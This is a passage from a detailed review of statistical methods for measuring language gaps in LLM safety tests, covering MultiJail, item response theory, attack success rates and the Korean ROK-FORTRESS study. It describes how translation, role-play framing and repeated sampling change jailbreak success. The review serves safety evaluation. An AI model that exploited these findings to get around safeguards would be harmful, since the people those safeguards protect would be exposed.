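If every γ is zero, all the models have the same gap on this scale. The random effects have an average of zero, and the analysis estimates how widely they vary. Leaving them out can make standard errors too large or too small. When Mandujano Reyes grouped exam questions only by subject, the standard error of a difference between two models was 0.0157, and adding an effect for each question reduced it to 0.0130. In a multilingual test, leaving out vᵢₗ would make the language effects look more certain than they are, because seven models failing on one bad translation would count as seven separate failures.

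Leaving out the interaction between model and language can hide an effect of language. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) had models morally judge people in Chinese and English stories. Its logistic regression included a random effect for each model but no interaction between model and story language, and it found almost no effect of story language. Some models were more lenient with Chinese stories and others were harsher, so the differences cancelled out.

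Researchers can also treat the languages and models as samples and estimate how much each contributes to the variation. *Clash of Languages* (2026) did this for political neutrality and estimated a variance of 1.01 between languages and 0.04 between models, but the interval for languages ran from 0.2 to 2.3. Such estimates are often imprecise when a study has few languages or models.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend mixed models for AI evaluation in general in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. The central distinction in *New Report*, a summary of this work by the American standards institute NIST, is between a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions and its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the fixed set without differing clearly on the wider population. Similarly, a claim about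 a language gap is less uncertain when it covers only the requests in MultiJail than when it covers harmful requests in general.

#### The answer depends on the scale

Two models can have the same gap between languages on one scale and different gaps on another. In this invented example, both models are less safe in Swahili than in English.

| | English | Swahili | Language gap (points) | Odds ratio |
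|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 3% | 2 | 3.06 |
| Model B | 20% | 30% | 10 | 1.71 |

Model B's gap is five times as large as model A's in percentage points, but model A's gap is larger when measured by the odds ratio, which is the odds in Swahili divided by the odds in English. If model B had model A's odds ratio, its Swahili rate would be 43%. A logistic model would therefore show a larger language effect for model A, while a test of percentage-point gaps would show a larger effect for model B, and both results would be correct.

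Percentage points are better for judging harm, since model B gives ten extra unsafe answers per hundred requests and model A only two. Odds ratios may be better for judging how well safety training carries over to another language, because a model with a 1% unsafe-answer rate in English can show a large difference in points only if its safeguards collapse. A paper that reports an interaction should state which scale it used. A gap has the same direction on both scales, so if one model is less safe in Swahili than in English and another is safer, the models differ on either scale.

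### Repeated answers and temperature

A language model normally picks each token at random from the likely ones, and the temperature setting controls how often it picks a less likely one. At temperature 0 it should always take the most likely token. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent each of 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, five times at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got more than one label across the 20 runs.

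At temperature 1, the label changed between runs for 12% to 24% of requests. Even at temperature 0, it changed for 5% to 12%, probably because of rounding differences in the hardware. Some of the changes came from the judge. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5-7B gave five identical answers to each of 154 requests, and the judge labelled the answers inconsistently for 9 of those requests.

Changes towards refusal on some requests tend to cancel changes away from it on others, so these figures do not mean that a refusal rate could be wrong by 20 points. One answer per request is much more reliable for estimating a rate over hundreds of requests than for judging any single request. Larsen also found that much of the instability came from requests for copyrighted text, and that counting partial compliance as refusal cut the average share of unstable requests from 24.9% to 11.4%.

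Miller splits the chance error in a rate into a part from the choice of requests and a part from the randomness of each answer. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these data noise and prediction noise. Repeating the same requests reduces only the second part. Suppose a model always refuses 90% of requests in some language and answers the other 10% unsafely half the time, for an unsafe rate of 5%. With 200 requests asked once each, the standard error is about 1.5 points. Asking each request ten times reduces it to 1.1 points, while asking 2,000 different requests once each reduces it to 0.5. An analyst who counts the ten answers to each request as separate observations will overstate the precision.

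Lowering the temperature makes a test more repeatable, but Miller advises against doing it for that reason, because it can change the quantity being measured. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to a certain kind of request 40% of the time in Bengali and 10% of the time in English. If temperature 0 always produced the more common outcome, both rates would be zero and a 30-point gap would disappear. If the rates were 60% and 40%, the gap would grow from 20 points to 100. Zhou and colleagues used temperature 0, as did Dahir, while Marx and Dunaiski used each provider's default settings, so differences between their results may partly reflect temperature.

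### Rates near zero and results that are not significant

The textbook 95% confidence interval for a rate p based on n observations is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If a model refuses all 100 requests, as Llama-3.1-8B did in Dahir's English test, this interval has zero width, which implies complete certainty. The bootstrap fails in the same way, because every resample of 100 refusals contains only refusals. Dahir therefore used the Wilson interval, which runs from 96% to 100% in this case.

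Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated data with a known true rate. With 100 observations, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Miller relies on the textbook formula, but mostly for benchmarks with thousands of questions. Bowyer and colleagues' advice is a better fit for tests of language gaps, which often have about 100 requests per language and rates close to zero.

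Small counts also make rankings unreliable. In *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical questions in nine languages, GPT-4o refused 6 of 400 questions in Swahili (1.5%, Wilson interval 0.7% to 3.2%) and 8 of 400 in Zulu (2.0%, Wilson interval 1.0% to 3.9%). The intervals largely overlap, so these results don't show which language has the higher refusal rate. The overall rate of 0.44% implies 16 refusals across all nine languages, so Swahili and Zulu account for 14 of them. That concentration is unlikely to be due to chance, unless the same few questions drew refusals in both languages.

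A test may find no significant difference simply because it is too small. By Miller's formula, a test needs about 200 requests to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference the size of the 12-to-2 result at the 0.05 level. Zhou and colleagues had close to that number, 188. Under the strictest threshold that Holm's method can require for six tests, the number needed rises to about 310, so their study was likely to miss some true effects of this size after correction.

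To show that two rates are practically equal, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose in advance the largest gap that would not matter, say 3 points, and check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between −3 and +3. DeepSeek's estimate for Chinese in the study by Zhou and colleagues, −0.5 points with an interval from −2.6 to +1.6, would pass. Gemini's difference between Spanish and Chinese was 0.0, but it would fail because its interval is too wide, running from −4.9 to +5.4.

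*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* sets such limits in advance and adds a null test that compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference. In a multilingual study, the null test would be a second run in English. Migone reports bypass rates without this comparison.

### When attack success rates can be compared

Even a large and highly significant difference can be meaningless if the two rates measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give two conditions that are together sufficient for attack success rates to be comparable. Conceptual coherence means that the underlying quantities are worth comparing, and measurement validity means that each rate measures its quantity well. To define the quantity, researchers must specify what counts as success, which harmful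 aims they are sampling from, and what the attacker can do, including how many attempts are allowed.

A medical trial that compared two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under an old one would fail the first condition. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a well-known study of attacks, which reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The rival got one answer per request, while the new method got 392 and counted as successful if at least one was harmful. If each answer independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 answers have a 98% chance of including at least one harmful answer.

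The number of attempts changes the gap between languages, as does the number of turns in a conversation. Suppose that, for every request, each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding in English and a 3% chance in Swahili.

| Attempts per request | English | Swahili | Language gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 2 |
| 50 | 39% | 78% | 39 |
| 392 | 98% | 100% | 2 |

The model is the same in every row, so studies of the same model can report very different gaps simply because they allow different numbers of attempts. Within a study, the number of attempts must be the same for each language, which it was not in the 2023 test behind GPT-4's 79% figure.

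Comparisons can mislead even when the number of attempts is equal. Chouldechova and colleagues asked two Llama 2 models the same 100 requests 49 times at each of 49 settings. On average, a single attempt succeeded about 20% of the time except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success rose with temperature. Some requests that never drew a harmful answer at lower temperatures occasionally did at higher ones. Similarly, a language in which a model refuses less consistently could look less safe over many attempts, even if the average answer is just as safe as in English.

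Measurement validity can fail because the requests aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that another study had used as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged one to be a clear violation, seven borderline and two harmless. A high success rate on such requests may show only that the model is helpful. In a multilingual test, translation could create a gap between languages by making borderline requests sound more or less harmful.

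It can also fail because of the judge. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate is on average

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge labels harmful, and FPR is the share of other answers that it wrongly labels harmful. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge labels 80% of answers correctly for each. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. These figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% for the first system, and 90% and 30% for the second. If the two systems were one model in two languages, the test would find a 14-point gap where none exists, and a larger sample would only make it more significant.

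Researchers who know the judge's error rates in each language can correct each measured rate by subtracting the FPR and dividing the result by TPR − FPR. In the example, (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 both give the true rate of 50%. To estimate the error rates, people who know the language have to label a sample of answers, including enough harmful ones to measure the TPR. If a model gives only a few harmful answers in a language, the corrected gap may be too uncertain to be useful.

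## Separating model, prompt and language with item response theory

Item response theory is a statistical method from educational testing that estimates pupils' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. If two pupils sit different maths papers and both score 60%, the scores do not show which pupil is better. If enough other pupils have answered the same questions, the method can estimate how hard each question is and place both pupils on one scale.

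In the common two-parameter version of item response theory, each question has a difficulty and a discrimination. The difficulty is the ability at which a pupil has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination is how sharply that chance rises with ability around that point. A question that good pupils nearly always get right and weak pupils nearly always get wrong has high discrimination.

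Safety researchers treat models as the pupils, harmful prompts as the questions and safe answers as the correct ones. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) defines a hard prompt as one that draws unsafe answers even from relatively safe models. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that discrimination, meaning how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones, varied about tenfold within each of eight safety benchmarks. A simple count of safe answers gives every prompt the same weight despite this variation.

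### Adding language to the model

Zhang, Patel, Truong and Koyejo (2026) extended the method to the ten languages of MultiJail. For prompt *i* in language *l*, the probability that model *m* answers safely is

P(safe) = σ(αᵢ × (θₘ + δₘₗ − βᵢ − γₗ − τᵢₗ)),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. The table defines the symbols and gives invented values for one model and one prompt.

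| Symbol | Meaning | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| αᵢ | Discrimination of the prompt | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| θₘ | Safety of the model | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| δₘₗ | Adjustment to this model's safety in the language | 0 | −0.2 |
| βᵢ | Hardness of the prompt | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| γₗ | Difficulty of the language for all models and prompts | 0 | 0.3 |
| τᵢₗ | Extra difficulty of this prompt in this language | 0 | 0.5 |

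In English, the sum in brackets is 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0. Multiplying by the discrimination gives 2.0, and σ(2.0) is 88%. In Swahili, the sum is 2.0 − 0.2 − 1.0 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0, and σ(0) is 50%. The language gap for this prompt is 38 percentage points. If the prompt had no special problem in Swahili, τ would be zero and the model would answer safely 73% of the time.

Apart from the discrimination parameter, these terms are the same as those in the mixed-effects model described earlier. The letters differ, and the signs are reversed because that model predicted unsafe answers. Here δ is the interaction between model and language, and τ is the effect of one translation of one prompt.

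English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are zero for English. θ is therefore the model's safety in English, although Zhang and colleagues call it language-agnostic. When they ranked the models by θ instead of by their unsafe rate over all ten languages, 43% moved by at least ten places. Some of that movement may only reflect the difference between a model's safety in English and its average over ten languages.

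The terms narrow down the possible causes of a gap but don't identify them. A bad translation should appear in τ, and if one developer neglected Swahili, that should appear in δ. But γ would rise in the same way if every developer had neglected Swahili or if the judge model scored Swahili answers too harshly.

### Prompts that change between languages

A maths question about baseball may be harder for pupils who have never seen the game, even if they are equally good at maths. Testing specialists call it differential item functioning when people of equal ability in two groups have different chances of answering a question correctly. The groups may differ in something the test is meant to measure, so differential item functioning does not always mean the question is flawed. In the model above, τ measures differential item functioning, with English as the comparison group.

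Separating γ from τ requires an extra assumption. If every prompt were one unit harder in Swahili, a γ of 1 with every τ at zero would predict the same answers as a γ of zero with every τ at 1. The usual solution is to choose anchors, which are prompts whose difficulty is assumed to change only by γ. Zhang and colleagues used 40 of MultiJail's 315 prompts as anchors, held their τ close to zero and estimated τ freely for the other 275.

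One standard method for choosing anchors yielded no prompt that behaved consistently enough in all ten languages. Another version produced anchors so similar in difficulty that γ and the average τ were almost impossible to tell apart, with a correlation of 0.94. Zhang and colleagues therefore used their own method, which ranked the prompts by how much their estimated difficulty and discrimination changed between languages.

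They also used a sparsity prior called the horseshoe, which is an assumption that most values of τ are near zero and a few may be very large. It pulls small differences towards zero and leaves large ones mostly unchanged. The prior is reasonable if translation damages a few prompts badly, but less so if it makes most of them slightly easier or harder.

To test the choice of anchors, Zhang and colleagues simulated data in which they knew which prompts changed between languages. When half the prompts changed in a pattern like the one in the real results, 27% of the chosen anchors were prompts that had changed, against about 50% for anchors picked at random. When half the prompts became harder and none became easier, the figure was 60%, worse than picking at random. So if translation tends to shift the difficulty of prompts in one direction, the estimated effect of language may include changes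 that come from the prompts.

Anchors also cannot separate γ from δ, because adding the same amount to γ and to every model's δ leaves the predictions unchanged. The δ estimates averaged −0.26 in languages other than English, so γ alone is not the average effect of a language.

Another assumption is that a prompt has the same discrimination in every language. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested this for ability rather than safety in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, using 102 models and the same maths problems in 11 languages. Agreement between the languages' rankings of the problems was 0.53 for difficulty but only 0.19 for discrimination, where 1 means identical rankings. Swahili was an outlier. Zhang and colleagues' own checks suggest a similar problem in MultiJail. A test for changes in discrimination flagged the average anchor prompt in 3.0 of the nine other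 languages and the average remaining prompt in 5.6.

Discrimination is also hard to estimate from a small number of models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had up to 192 models, far more than Zhang and colleagues. They split their sample into two halves and fitted the two-parameter model to each separately. The 25 most discriminating AdvBench prompts in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other, or 68% after the researchers added priors.

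### The reversed gap by model family

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 commercial models at up to four temperature settings each, giving 61 configurations. Each configuration answered each of the 315 prompts ten times in each of ten languages, for about 1.9 million answers in total. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judged the answers. The last column counts the configurations that were less safe in English than in any of the other nine languages.

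| Developer (family) | Models | Configurations | Least safe in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini) | 6 | 24 | 0 |
| xAI (Grok) | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| OpenAI (GPT) | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude) | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 16 | 61 | 22 |

The same 22 configurations show the reversed gap in the raw unsafe rates, so the reversal does not depend on the anchors, the prior or any other part of the statistical model. When Zhang and colleagues refitted the model with each of the other languages as the reference, 19 to 22 configurations still showed it.

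However, the 22 configurations are not independent, because changing the temperature barely changed a model's estimated safety. When Zhang and colleagues kept one configuration per model, 6 of the 16 models were least safe in English. Those six must be the four Grok models, DeepSeek's model and one Claude model.

Most of the evidence comes from Grok, whose configurations gave unsafe answers to between 5.3% and 28.1% of prompts, averaged over the ten languages. The reversal was largest in the versions that answer immediately, with unsafe rates of 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. In the versions that reason first, the rates were 10.0% and 6.8%. The odds ratio between the two languages is also closer to 1 in the reasoning versions, so their lower unsafe rates only partly account for the smaller gap.

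DeepSeek's reversal is weaker evidence. In the sample that Zhang and colleagues used to compare judges, its unsafe rate was about 2.8%, compared with 6.5% for GPT-4o mini. A rate of 2.8% is roughly nine of the 315 prompts per language, so a few prompts could decide which language comes last, even with each prompt repeated ten times.

Results from other tests of the same model families are mixed. The reversal partly reappeared when Zhang and colleagues used XSafety. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares English with an average over four languages that includes English. When English is removed from that average, DeepSeek V3.2 responded safely about 53% of the time in the other three languages and 49% in English. Grok 4.3 responded safely 72% of the time in both, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was slightly safer in English. In Marx and Dunaiski's test of single MultiJail prompts, English was the safest language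 for every model, including older ones from xAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic.

Adversarial prompts can produce a gap in the opposite direction. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...*, report that under one type of attack Grok 4.1 Fast was 97% safe in English and 3% safe in Chinese. They tried 30 attacks and highlighted this result as striking, so it is not typical. But it shows that Grok 4.1 Fast, which Zhang and colleagues also tested, is not always more cautious outside English.

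Zhang and colleagues tested only closed models, so they could not see whether the reversal also occurs in open ones. It does in at least one case. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Llama was most vulnerable in English, while translation raised the success rate of HarmBench attacks on Olmo from 0% to 13.7%.

### Could the test have produced the reversal?

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports a reversed gap of 35 points in Yoruba for the open model Aya 101 and attributes it to the model's very poor comprehension of the language. Zhang and colleagues checked for this problem in Grok by using a small GPT model to flag answers that showed a failure to understand the language. The table gives the results for English and the three low-resource languages, with 50,400 answers in each. The corrected rate excludes blocked answers and those the GPT model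 flagged.

| Language | Flagged answers | Unsafe (%) | Unsafe, corrected (%) | Corrected language gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 288 | 22.0 | 22.3 | |
| Javanese | 2,040 | 15.4 | 16.1 | −6.2 |
| Swahili | 907 | 14.7 | 15.0 | −7.3 |
| Bengali | 330 | 12.3 | 12.5 | −9.8 |

The check flagged 2.2% of the answers in the three low-resource languages. Some of these flags may be wrong, because the check also flagged 288 answers in English, which Grok understands, and only slightly more in Bengali. Even if every flagged Javanese answer had been unsafe, the unsafe rate in Javanese would have been about 19.5%, still below the English rate. However, the check would miss answers that are on topic but vague because Grok writes Javanese badly, so weak language skills may still explain part of the gap.

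The judge is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. Two people checked 300 answers and agreed with GPT-5.2's safety labels on 93% and 97% of them. Zhang and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro label 9,450 answers from three configurations, and these judges agreed with GPT-5.2 on 94% and 95% of them. Switching judges changed the overall unsafe rates by less than four percentage points. The largest change was for Grok, whose rate rose from 28.8% to 32.7% with Claude as the judge.

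At least two of the three judge models disagreed on 16.0% of Javanese answers and 11.6% of Bengali ones, compared with 9.5% of English ones. The human check covered only 30 answers per language, probably including just a few unsafe ones, and the two people presumably relied on translations for most of the ten languages. Still, for judging errors to explain Grok's whole gap in Bengali, GPT-5.2 would have had to miss about 44% of the harmful Bengali answers while missing none in English. Errors that large should have produced more disagreement with the other judges, unless all three miss the same harmful answers.

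An effect of writing the prompts in English is harder to rule out. People chose the prompts because they sound harmful to English speakers, and a translation can be accurate but less pointed. Zhang and colleagues argue that unfamiliar, translated wording should make models less safe, not safer, and that an effect of the prompts should appear in every model family. Neither argument is conclusive. A translation that weakens a request can make a harmful answer less likely, and this would lower the unsafe rate more in a permissive model like Grok than in one that already refuses nearly everything. The XSafety results do not resolve this, because Zhang and colleagues describe its prompts as English-authored too. A better test would start with prompts written by Bengali speakers and translate them into English.

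### Which prompts become harder in translation

The results for the prompt-language term τ are separate from the reversal, because a model family can be least safe in English overall while particular prompts are harder in other languages. Zhang and colleagues found that τ was larger than the size of the overall language effect, γ, for 44% of prompts in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, but only 17% to 27% in the other seven languages, including Bengali.

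This count depends partly on γ, because a language with a small overall effect has a lower threshold. Javanese still ranks first by mean absolute τ (0.89), but Korean ranks second (0.78) and Swahili sixth of nine (0.60). The evidence that prompts behave unusually is therefore stronger for Javanese than for Swahili.

Models were also less consistent in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali. In these languages, a model's ten answers to the same prompt more often included both safe and unsafe ones, which helps an attacker who can try repeatedly.

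Zhang and colleagues also report that the largest values of τ cluster in physical harms such as theft and weapons. The result for theft depends heavily on one prompt about stealing a car. Theft accounts for 18 of the 100 largest values, with an average of 4.0, but at least eight of the 18 are translations of that prompt. Without these eight, the average for theft falls to about 2.1, slightly below the 2.2 for discrimination, while weapons still average 2.7.

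A prompt with a large τ in at least eight of the nine other languages may be unusual mainly in English. Models may refuse the English version because it uses a familiar slang term for the crime, but fail to recognise the crime in the plainer translations. The list of most affected prompts depends on the reference language. When Zhang and colleagues changed it, any two top-100 lists shared about 55 prompts on average, far more than chance would produce.

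The car prompt is also mistranslated in Bengali. It asks about warming the car up, yet 57% of the answers counted as unsafe. Another mistranslation turned a question about drugging someone's drink into one about drinking it. Helpful answers to the mistranslated questions would be mostly harmless, so some of the unsafe labels are probably wrong.

Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 translations and found 40 of them poor or unintelligible. Six of the 50 translations with the largest values of τ were severe mistranslations, whereas about two would be expected by chance. Overall, though, automatic measures of translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, and the human ratings explained less.

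Translation may still matter despite the 1% figure. The automatic measures assess quality poorly (in Chinese, their average correlation with the human ratings was only 0.09), and a few very bad translations among hundreds of good ones have little effect on a correlation. The native speakers also did not rate the Swahili or Javanese translations, and τ was largest in Javanese.

To look for causes other than translation errors, native speakers examined 30 prompts with perfect translations and extreme values of τ. They found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to the FBI or American social security numbers. In five of the 12, the translation also seemed less threatening or differed in tone. The study had no comparison group of prompts with τ near zero, so such mismatches might be equally common there. Zhang and colleagues treat cultural mismatch as a plausible but unconfirmed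 cause.

Whatever its causes, τ is more than random variation between answers, since its values correlated at about 0.9 between separate groups of the ten passes and including it improved predictions of answers left out of the fitting. Given one safe and one unsafe answer, the statistical model assigned the safe one a higher probability of being safe 94% of the time with τ and 89% without it. For a model family left out of the fitting, the figure was only 83%, below the 86% achieved by a simple table of how often the other families answered each prompt safely in each language.

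### One kind of safety or several

The item response model gives each configuration a single safety score, θ, which makes sense only if models that are safe on one kind of harm tend to be safe on others. Zhang and colleagues tested this with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits that could explain the correlations between many scores. One factor dominated across MultiJail's 18 categories of harm. This is partly to be expected from the choice of models, because a quarter of the configurations were Grok and several of those were much more permissive than the rest, which can make scores in all the categories rise and fall together.

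One factor is not enough to describe safety tests in general. In the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, one factor explained only 47% of the variation between models across eight benchmarks. Three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on a test of over-refusal (correlation about −0.7). Even HarmBench alone may need more than one factor. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) favours a statistical model with separate factors for HarmBench's standard, contextual and copyright prompts.

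MultiJail has no matched harmless requests, so θ may measure refusal strictness as much as safety. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate how harmful the English prompts looked, and it rated 45 of the 315 as harmless or mostly open to a harmless reading. One asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card, and refusing such a request does not make a model safer.

### Why Grok might be less safe in English

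Zhang and colleagues do not explain what causes the reversal, though they suggest that developers may aim for different balances between helpfulness and safety. xAI's documents support this for Grok's overall rate. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the model should refuse requests that show a clear intent to cause serious harm, such as violent crime, hacking or fraud. The policy that Zhang and colleagues gave their judge also covers targeted harassment and unqualified medical, legal or financial advice. Grok could therefore follow its developer's policy and still be labelled unsafe.

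A permissive policy does not explain why Grok is less permissive in Bengali than in English. xAI may have used mostly English examples to train Grok not to over-refuse, and this training may have carried over only partly to other languages. The reversed gap would then be a training effect, caused by permissiveness rather than caution failing to transfer. If so, Grok should also refuse more harmless requests in Bengali than in English, but MultiJail cannot test this.

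xAI's own results do not help much. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) admits that earlier cards had reported refusal results for English prompts only, by mistake, although the test set covers six languages. Grok 4 Fast had answered 0% of the harmful prompts in the English-only test, and Grok 4.1 answered 5% to 7% in the full one. xAI warns against comparing these figures directly and gives no rates for individual languages. Bengali, Swahili and Javanese are not among the six.

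## Experiments that change language and setting separately

Translating a whole request changes several things at once. Suppose a model refuses to help someone forge an American driving licence, but helps when the same request is written in Korean. The model may be less cautious in Korean, it may treat forging a foreign document as less serious, or the translation may have softened the request. Replacing the American licence with a Korean one makes the request more realistic, but changes the setting as well as the language.

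A factorial design tests every combination of language and setting, so two languages and two national settings give four versions of each request. The unsafe compliance rates in this example are invented.

| | American setting | Korean setting |
|---|---|---|
| English | 40% | 34% |
| Korean | 30% | 28% |

Switching to Korean lowers the rate by 10 points in the American setting but by only 6 in the Korean one. This 4-point difference is the interaction between language and setting. A test that only translates American requests would measure a 10-point effect, which is too large for requests about Korea.

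### Korean versions of American attacks

One study with this design is *ROK-FORTRESS*, by researchers at the Korea AI Safety Institute and Scale AI, an American company that sells AI training data and evaluations. It tested 14 models on 1,235 adversarial tasks about weapons, political violence, crime and leaks of sensitive information. Of these, 670 mention particular places, people or institutions and come in all four versions. The other 565 have no national setting and come only in English and Korean. Native Korean speakers translated the tasks and replaced American references with comparable Korean ones. For example, Groom Lake, an American military test site, became South Korea's Anheung Test Site.

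Each task has up to seven yes-or-no questions about harmful details in the answer, with weights of 1, 2 or 3 for severity. A panel of three judge models answers them, somewhat less accurately for Korean than for English. A refusal has a risk score of zero. Any other answer scores

100 × (total weight of the harmful details present) / (total weight of all the details on the list).

If the details have weights 3, 2 and 1 and the answer contains only the one with weight 2, the score is 33. A model's risk score is its average score over all tasks. It can fall because the model refuses more often or because its answers contain fewer harmful details, so it differs from an unsafe compliance rate.

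The study subtracts the Korean score from the English one, so a positive effect means less risk in Korean. The language gap uses the opposite sign. On average, the Korean language lowered risk by 10.2 points and the Korean setting lowered it by 4.5. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first comes from the 565 tasks without a setting and the second from the other 670. The 95% interval for the language effect, 9.3 to 11.1, is probably too narrow, because the bootstrap treated the 14 models' answers to the same task as independent. The direction of the language effect is clearer, since 12 of the 14 models scored lower in Korean.

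The table gives effects in points for each model. The first two columns leave out refusals, and the last includes them.

| Model | Korean language | Korean setting | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +4.3 | +1.3 | −1.0 |
| o4-mini | +3.9 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +8.3 | +2.5 | +1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +10.7 | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.9 | +4.6 | +1.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +16.3 | +5.9 | +1.8 |
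| Kimi K2 | +7.3 | +3.3 | −3.4 |
| Llama 4 | +17.4 | +2.4 | +5.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +28.4 | +1.0 | +3.2 |
| Qwen 3 | −3.0 | +6.4 | +3.0 |
| K-EXAONE (Korean) | +14.8 | +12.1 | +7.7 |
| HyperCLOVA X (Korean) | +19.0 | +5.0 | −1.8 |
| Kanana 2 (Korean) | +8.0 | +3.7 | +7.0 |
| Solar Open (Korean) | +4.4 | +2.7 | −2.1 |

Excluding refusals barely changes the average effects, which are then 9.9 and 3.8 points. Most of the fall in risk therefore seems to come from answers with fewer harmful details. This comparison is imperfect because a model may answer different tasks in the two languages, and those it still answers in Korean may be milder.

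A positive interaction means that switching to Korean lowers risk by more in the American setting than in the Korean one. Only K-EXAONE and Kanana 2 had interactions that remained significant after correction for 14 tests. The researchers suggest that either the Korean language or a Korean setting can make these models cautious, so adding the other has less effect. But HyperCLOVA X and Solar Open, which are also Korean models, show no such effect. Part of K-EXAONE's interaction may arise because it is measured in points rather than percentages. If switching to Korean cut the model's risk by 30% in both settings, a starting score 12 points lower in the Korean setting would alone produce an interaction of 3.6 points.

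Changing the setting can also change how serious or unlawful a request is. Claude Opus 4.5 gave detailed help with acquiring an untraceable gun in Dallas but refused when the city was Incheon, citing local law. Llama 4, by contrast, planned a smuggling route from China to South Korea but refused to plan one from Mexico to the United States.

### The same requests without the attack

The adversarial prompts wrap a harmful request in a framing such as role play or a fictional story. To test how much the framing mattered, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro reduce each task to one or two plain sentences, and people checked the results. The 14 models complied with only 9.6% of these direct requests on average, and the mean language effect fell to 0.9 points.

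Large effects in opposite directions partly cancel out in that mean. The five closed models complied less often in Korean (average effect +4.5), while the five general-purpose open models complied more often (average −6.0). Among the Korean models, the effect was +15.0 for HyperCLOVA X, +7.1 for Kanana 2, and near zero for the other two. Leaving out HyperCLOVA X alone would move the overall mean to about −0.2. Four of the five open models showed no such weakness in the study's MultiJail rerun, which used better-known requests and different languages.

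The fall from 10.2 to 0.9 also involves a change of measure, because the direct test counts compliant answers instead of using the risk score. Refusal rates are more comparable, so the next table gives the percentage of adversarial prompts, and of their harmless counterparts, that the models refused.

| Version | Harmful, closed models | Harmful, open models | Harmless, closed models | Harmless, open models |
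|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, American or no setting | 61.2 | 23.2 | 7.0 | 4.6 |
| Korean, American or no setting | 65.9 | 26.5 | 11.3 | 5.9 |
| English, Korean setting | 63.7 | 25.4 | 10.9 | 6.7 |
| Korean, Korean setting | 68.2 | 29.2 | 14.7 | 7.9 |

With the adversarial framing, closed models refused 4.7 points more harmful prompts in Korean than in English. Without it, they complied with 4.5 points fewer in Korean than in English, so the framing made almost no difference to the gap between the languages on this measure. For open models, the gap reversed. They refused 3.3 points more prompts in Korean with the framing but complied with 6.0 points more without it, although the 3.3-point figure seems to include the four Korean models as well.

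The researchers offer two explanations, and each seems to fit a different group. One is that the attacks work best in English because their writers repeatedly refined them against American models. Translation may remove whatever made the wording effective, as it may have done with Marx and Dunaiski's scripted conversations. This explanation fits the open models, whose apparent advantage in Korean disappeared once the framing was removed.

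The other explanation is that models are generally more cautious in Korean, which fits the closed models better. In the first two rows of the table, switching to Korean increased their refusals of harmful and harmless prompts by similar amounts, 4.7 and 4.3 points. In the open models, the increases were 3.3 and 1.3 points. The harmless prompts are deliberately borderline, so over-refusal in everyday use is probably lower. General caution doesn't explain why most closed models gave less harmful detail in Korean when they did answer. Attacks tuned to English may have contributed.

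### Translating one part of a request

Zhou and colleagues also varied the language within a single sentence. They separately translated the wording that asks for something, such as "write a script", and the harmful content into Chinese or Spanish, and left the connecting words in English. The table gives the difference in refusal rates, over 190 requests, between the two versions with only one part translated. A positive number means the model refused more often when the harmful content stayed in English.

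| Model | Spanish (points) | Chinese (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +5.3 | +5.3 |
| DeepSeek | +5.3 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.5 | +1.6 |
| Mistral Small 4 | +13.7 | +2.6 |

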